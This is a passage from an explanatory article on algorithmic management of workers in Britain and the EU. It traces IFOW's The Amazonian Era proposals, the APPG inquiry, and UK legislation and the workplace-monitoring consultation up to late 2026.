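CEC European Managers, a confederation of managers' organisations, reports findings from the EU agency Eurofound that autonomy has expanded across the EU, while work intensity remains a "pressure point". These findings count against any claim that European workers in general have lost autonomy, though a gain for the majority could hide a loss among warehouse workers and drivers.

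Surveys of the worst affected sectors find more harm. In a Danish study published by FEPS, a social-democratic think tank, union members managed by computer systems reported less autonomy, more work, more stress and less trust between staff and employer. This kind of management was already widespread in warehouses, customer service and telemarketing. The results closely match IFOW's findings, but they are not a fully independent check, because both studies rely on union members' own accounts of how the software affected them.

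Both the use of algorithmic management and the outcomes for workers vary widely by country. In Poland, software assigns tasks to 40% of workers, almost twice the EU average, according to the Joint Research Centre (JRC) report *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), JRC researchers found that the links with reduced autonomy and intensified work were almost entirely confined to Central and Eastern Europe, while results in Western Europe were generally neutral. Because similar software was associated with such different outcomes, they conclude that labour market institutions are key to preventing harm.

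It would take a survey like AIM-WORK to establish which group Britain resembles. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that works councils, the elected staff bodies that German employers must consult, may explain why Germany has little physical platformisation despite its large manufacturing sector. Few British firms have anything similar. But Ireland, perhaps the closest comparison in the survey, had rather few workers in the physical and full categories despite some of the highest rates of algorithmic management in the EU.

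The JRC's explanation also implies that employers could run the same kind of software with less harm. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested this in a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design of a new technology. They agreed on a version that they thought would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve workers' jobs. However, they judged only a design, and Milanez calls for trials with more participants, sectors and countries.

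## Attention, recommendations and what became of them

Gilbert and Thomas's main proposals would let employers keep using algorithmic management software if they examined its effects, told staff about it and gave them a say. In USDAW's survey, 65% of respondents disagreed that their employer consulted staff about new technology, which helps to explain these proposals.

### What the report proposed

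The most ambitious proposal was an Accountability for Algorithms Act. It would require employers to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented check of a system's likely effects on people, before using the system and again afterwards. If they found harm, they would have to change the system. IFOW's Equality Task Force had first proposed the act in *Mind the Gap* (2020), and *The Amazonian Era* added new evidence for it.

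Thomas also wanted the government's promised Employment Bill to include a schedule of "Day 1" digital rights. Workers would have these rights from their first day in a job, which matters for a temporary packer who may be gone in three months. New disclosure duties would make employers explain their systems, which would help the two-thirds of respondents who had no confidence that they knew how their employer used data to judge them.

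A joint forum of regulators, led by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, would deal with cases that fall under more than one area of law. The supermarket's record of Virginia's scanning speed is a data protection matter, but it also concerns the equality regulator if the target penalises disabled cashiers, and the health and safety regulator if the pace injures someone. Without the forum, no single body would have to look at the whole system.

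Unions would gain the right to bargain over algorithms as they do over pay, and Thomas called for the repeal of "anti-union laws". The vaguest of the main proposals was a "Work 5.0 Strategy", drawn up with industry, unions and civil society, which the Cabinet Office would run across departments.

Some smaller recommendations did not require new legislation. Gilbert and Thomas wanted the Health and Safety Executive to investigate incidents and publish guidance on the health risks of work intensified by algorithms. They asked regulators and civil society to bring test cases under existing law. They also asked the Office for National Statistics to measure firms' use of automation, starting with its Annual Business Survey.

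### The response in 2021

Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, responded to the report on 13 May 2021, the day IFOW published it. IFOW reproduced her statement in *Angela Rayner MP, Shadow Secretary of State for the Future of Work* (2021). She said that intrusive technologies associated with the gig economy were "becoming commonplace" and called for an Employment Bill that would cover "the use of algorithms to manage people". According to Thomas, this was her first comment as shadow secretary for the future of work. Rayner accepted the report's main claim but did not mention impact assessments or an Accountability for Algorithms Act.

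The Employment Bill had already been left out of the Queen's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme. *Keir Starmer was right on one thing in his reshuffle*, a City AM comment article from the same month, called the omission "a major let down". The article welcomed Rayner's new post and described algorithmic tools spreading from gig work into offices. It did not mention IFOW, so interest in the subject evidently did not depend on the report.

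Conservative MP David Davis and Labour MP Clive Lewis, who were chairing a new parliamentary inquiry into AI and surveillance at work, wrote about it in *The Times*. Thomas says they cited the report's findings. This is the best-documented appearance of the report in a large newspaper, but Davis and Lewis had a reason to promote the inquiry. Trade coverage included the article on The People Space, which presented Unilever's experience as a more hopeful example.

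Much of what is known about the reception comes from IFOW. Its news items from that month mention no criticism and no reply from Amazon, a retailer or an employers' body. As a campaigning charity, IFOW had little reason to publicise either, so their absence is weak evidence that nobody objected.

### The New Frontier

The all-party parliamentary group (APPG) on the Future of Work, an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers, ran the inquiry from May to July 2021, with evidence sessions on 18 May, 8 June and 13 July. The group's report, *The New Frontier* (November 2021), cites growing public concern about AI and surveillance at work, and *The Amazonian Era*, as reasons for the inquiry. The first session came five days after IFOW published *The Amazonian Era*, so the group had presumably planned the inquiry before then.

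James Bloodworth, a journalist who had worked undercover in low-paid jobs, told the inquiry that managers gave staff targets based on how fast other people were supposedly working. Workers could not check whether anyone had reached those speeds, but could lose their jobs for failing to match them. Under IFOW's proposed disclosure duties, an employer might have had to show where such a target came from.

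The APPG's endorsement of IFOW's ideas was not independent, because IFOW was the group's research partner and helped research and write *The New Frontier*. The people who gave evidence included Gilbert, IFOW trustee Anne-Marie Imafidon, and Helen Mountfield, the barrister who had chaired IFOW's Equality Task Force. None of the ten witnesses the group thanks by name represented Amazon or any other retailer. Still, the support of Davis, Lewis and their fellow chair Jim Knight, a Labour peer, shows that the proposals could appeal to politicians from both main parties. But an APPG has no official standing, and the government does not have to answer its reports.

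The group made five recommendations, which largely follow IFOW's:

1. Pass an Accountability for Algorithms Act covering public and private employers.
2. Give workers new rights to a full explanation of the systems used on them, to involvement in designing and using those systems, to flexible working, to disconnect outside working hours and to reasonable notice of shifts.
3. Let unions and specialist charities exercise some of these rights for workers, require employers to consult unions before introducing high-risk AI, and fund training through the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions.
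4. Expand the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, an existing group of regulators, and let it suspend the use of a system or impose conditions.
5. Make the principles of good work part of the national AI strategy, and start a Work 5.0 Strategy alongside it.

The APPG moved the digital rights from the missing Employment Bill into a schedule of the proposed act. It also left out the call to repeal anti-union laws, perhaps to keep its Conservative members' support.

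To support the right to involvement, the group cited a poll by the TUC and the research firm BritainThinks in which only 31% of workers agreed that staff at their workplace were consulted before new technology was introduced. This is consistent with USDAW's 65%, although the questions differed and the 31% would also exclude people who did not know. In IFOW's survey, 49% of USDAW members thought that more consultation would mean the systems were better designed and used more effectively.

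### How the impact assessment would work

The APPG's model for an impact assessment has four parts. Before buying or installing a system, an employer would identify the people it could affect, particularly those in vulnerable groups. It would then analyse the risks and ways to prevent them, with the Good Work Charter as a possible checklist. Next, it would change the design where necessary and disclose its decisions. Finally, it would keep assessing the system while it was in use.

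At Virginia's supermarket, the assessment might begin by listing the cashiers, including any whose disability slows their scanning. They would probably say that one cashier has little control over the length of a queue. The supermarket could then use queue reports to decide how many tills to open, but not to appraise individual cashiers. After installing the system, it would check whether slower cashiers were losing shifts.

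Employers already have to do a data protection impact assessment before high-risk monitoring. That assessment might establish that the supermarket needs the data and stores it securely without anyone checking whether workers can meet the target. Mountfield told the inquiry that the Equality Act generally doesn't require employers or software designers to consider discrimination in advance. A worker may be able to bring a claim later, but by then the employer has built its rota around the system.

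An employer assessing its own system has an interest in finding it harmless. The APPG wanted some independent evaluation but left the details to regulators and industry bodies. The duty to assess would also apply only to systems with significant effects on work or workers, so a manager who downloads a free scheduling app would first have to recognise that the app might qualify.

Developers worried that full explanations could expose trade secrets and help workers game the software. The APPG proposed giving workers a clear account of a system's purpose, measurements and effects, and reserving sensitive details for regulators. This would probably protect a company's code, but it would do less to stop gaming, because a worker who knows what the system measures can concentrate on that and neglect everything else. However, staff in the Irish store Evans and Kitchin studied were already working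 "for the data" without any right to such an account.

### British law by December 2026

Parliament has not passed an Accountability for Algorithms Act. Labour's *Plan to Make Work Pay* made a narrower promise, that proposals to introduce surveillance technology would "at a minimum" be subject to consultation and negotiation with unions or elected staff representatives. This resembles IFOW's proposal on collective bargaining, but the TUC had published its own manifesto on AI at work in March 2021, two months before *The Amazonian Era*, so the resemblance alone is poor evidence that IFOW influenced the promise.

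The Employment Rights Act 2025, the Labour government's main employment law, does not contain the promised duty, but it does address some of the insecurity that Gilbert and Thomas described. Once the relevant parts are in force, employers will have to offer guaranteed hours to many people on zero-hours and low-hours contracts who regularly work more, and give them reasonable notice of shifts. Whether this helps a shop assistant who has a 16-hour contract but usually works 30 depends on how regulations define "low hours".

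The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved partly in the opposite direction. It lets organisations use software alone to make significant decisions about people, which data protection law had previously allowed in only a few circumstances. Tighter limits apply where the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. Employers must give workers information about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. But these safeguards cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If Virginia's manager genuinely considers her queue report before cutting her shifts, the safeguards do not apply, even though the software set the staffing level and the measure of her performance.

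*Employment* (Leong, 2025), a written parliamentary answer from September 2025, confirmed that the government was committed to consultation and negotiation over monitoring technology. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026, repeats the promise but also asks whether the government should act at all, and calls non-intervention "a legitimate outcome". The law firm Littler still describes it as the first significant step towards delivering Labour's commitments on workplace surveillance.

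The government set out three options and expressed no settled preference.

| Option | What it would do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory code of practice | Set standards that employment tribunals take into account | Creates no new right to consultation |
| Duty to consult and negotiate | Make employers seek agreement with a union or elected representatives | Needs a new act and costs employers more time |
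| Guidance | Give practical advice and examples | Employers can ignore it |

A tribunal could raise a worker's compensation by up to 25% if the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, but only if the worker had already won some other claim, such as unfair dismissal. The code would do little about work intensification, because it would give no claim to a worker whose employer's software made her work much faster without leading to a dismissal or discrimination.

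The TUC quoted Labour's original promise in *Make Work Pay*, its response of 28 September, and said that employers were introducing monitoring without the negotiation needed to use it fairly and effectively. It cited a survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had no confidence in how their employer involved them in decisions about technology. That survey dates from 2020 and covers only union members, so it shares some of the weaknesses of USDAW's.

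The CBI, a large employers' organisation, was still collecting its members' views in July (*Tell us how new workplace monitoring rules could affect your business*, 2026). The UK government listed several objections employers might raise to a legal duty. Small firms often have no personnel department to run a negotiation, and delays could put them off useful technology. Software also tends to arrive in stages. A retailer might test a scheduling app in one shop, extend it to fifty and then receive an update that ranks staff by speed. Negotiating at every stage would take up staff representatives' time as well as managers', but a single negotiation at the start could miss the most harmful change.

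These are good reasons to design the duty carefully, for example by limiting it to high-risk systems and major changes, but weaker reasons to have no duty at all. Under the government's version, an employer that had listened and negotiated properly could still install the software without reaching agreement.

The government also acknowledged that estimates of the share of employers that use monitoring technology range from 20% to 85%, partly because definitions differ. Gilbert and Thomas had asked for official measurements five years earlier, and better figures would have made it easier to decide whether a new law was worth the cost.

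EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the Platform Work Directive, which gives people who work through platforms rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). A planned Quality Jobs Act could extend protection to conventional employees, but *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reported on 30 November that the European Commission had not yet adopted it.

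### Do rights and consultation help?

IFOW published *Governing the Innovation Ecosystem*, by Gilbert and four co-authors, eight days before the British consultation closed. They used a survey of more than 5,000 working adults in the UK to compare the kinds of automation people experienced with how strong they thought their rights were and whether they had access to a union or other representation.

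Workers who thought they had stronger rights were more likely to use technology that supported their judgement, and less likely to experience some forms of monitoring and algorithmic control. Those with access to a union tended to think their rights were stronger. Other ways for workers to express their views, such as a non-union staff forum, did not necessarily protect them from harmful automation.

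The survey cannot show that rights caused the better outcomes. People in senior jobs tend to have more discretion and may also feel more secure about their rights. Causation could also run the other way, since workers who are not closely managed by software have little reason to feel powerless. IFOW was also testing a view it had campaigned for since at least 2021. The finding on non-union channels still matters for the government's proposed duty, which would rely on elected representatives where there is no union. IFOW now recommends a statutory right to bargain collectively over AI at work, which would go further than consultation.

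A union may change how an employer uses software without reducing how much it uses. That would reconcile IFOW's results with the European survey that found slightly more algorithmic management in workplaces with a union.

The OECD tested consultation more directly in an experiment with three German firms. Aloisi and De Stefano report that consultation improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains from a new technology. They are very probably describing Milanez's laboratory experiment. If so, the result shows less than their account suggests, because the participants judged only a design. They were also used to works councils, which have legal powers that British staff forums lack.

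The experiment is evidence against the assumption that any concession to workers must reduce the firm's output. It doesn't show how long negotiation would take in a small British company, which is the employers' more practical concern. A retail chain could test both points by negotiating over scheduling software in some of its shops and installing the same software as usual in the others, then comparing delays, output, staff turnover and injuries.
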